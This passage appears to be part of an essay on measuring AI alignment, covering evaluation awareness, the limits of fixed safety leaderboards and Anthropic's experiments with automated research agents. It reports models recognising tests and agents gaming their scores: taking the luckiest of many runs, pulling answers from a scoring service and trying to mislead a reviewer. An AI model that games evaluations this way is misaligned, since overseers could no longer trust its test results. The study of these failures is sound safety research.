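Evaluation awareness may have a large effect on some models and tests and a negligible effect on others, and a developer who sees a low rate of deception usually cannot tell which case applies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

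Image researchers could usually get round gradient masking, a problem related to evaluation awareness, because anyone with a copy of the network could design a new attack. Correcting for evaluation awareness requires a test that the model does not recognise, and newer models seem to be better at recognising tests.

Researchers have partial remedies for models that behave differently when they notice a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals. Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations by removing the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still showed, even after they replaced nine messages.

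A third option is to publish a recognition score next to every safety score, as Li and colleagues recommend. It would serve the same purpose as AutoAttack's warning flag.

### Whether a fixed score helps or narrows the work

Supporters of an alignment leaderboard can point to the false gains that developers of adversarial defences reported before RobustBench existed. A fixed score also lets small teams work on the same problem and see whether a new idea helps. Without one, a company's claim that its latest model is better aligned rests on tests the company chose.

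The opposing case is that a fixed score draws effort to whatever is easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this case most fully. Its argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system, a judgement that may be systematically wrong.

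Combining many proxies helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five tests. If the results are independent, it passes all five one time in 100,000. If the tests share one flaw, such as the model recognising all of them, it could pass all five 10% of the time. An assessment that assumes independence would then underestimate that chance by a factor of 10,000, even though the 10% figure for each test was accurate.

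Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone notices the mistake. The false gains on RobustBench did little harm beyond distorting the rankings, so the field had time to find them.

The robustness record gives some support to both sides. The leaderboard exposed false gains, but some choices that raised the main score weakened networks against other attacks. Croce and colleagues described resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Still, a network that fails such a narrow test has a real weakness. A staged test can also reveal a real weakness if the situation is realistic enough that the model does not treat it as a game.

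A good score on a fixed alignment test is much less reliable evidence than a bad one, especially if the test mostly tracks general capability, as about half of the safety tests examined in *Safetywashing* did. Developers could therefore use these scores to reject models and training methods, but would need other evidence before releasing a powerful system.

### Automated researchers and cheap scores

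AI agents that do research make the dispute more urgent, because they can test hundreds of ideas if a program can score each one, and they can also find flaws in the scoring. Wen and colleagues' agents found patterns in the data that predicted the answers without any supervision, kept the luckiest of many random runs, and extracted some of the correct answers from the scoring service. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. A limit on submissions stopped them only when it was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours. The agents had effectively tuned their methods on the test set, so the score of 0.97 is probably too high, which is consistent with the weak result on Claude Sonnet 4.

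A later Anthropic project had more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks.

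On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

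The team also hid some tests from the agents. They used one hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then checked the chosen method with Petri, an automated auditor that holds multi-turn conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They did not use the Petri results to select methods in this part of the study.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study (2026). For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods did better under Petri in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This supports the worry about narrow proxies and suggests that using several different tests can reduce the problem.

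The study is weaker evidence that agents are better researchers than people. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

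Chen and colleagues still found some cheating. They had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved each method. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and the team did not include any of them in its reported results. The low count is reassuring only about agents that do not hide their intentions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

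The most ambitious experiment shows the limits of the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Petri was both the score that the agent optimised and the measure of success, so the experiment lacked the kind of independent check the team had used on the small models. The team did reject any method that made the model more aware of being tested, which rules out one way of gaming the score if their measure of awareness is sound.

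All of these experiments need an existing benchmark that produces results quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that existing benchmarks need replacing as the tasks become easier for models. Replacing them would break the continuity that RobustBench kept. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Testing a single idea would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and they warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.
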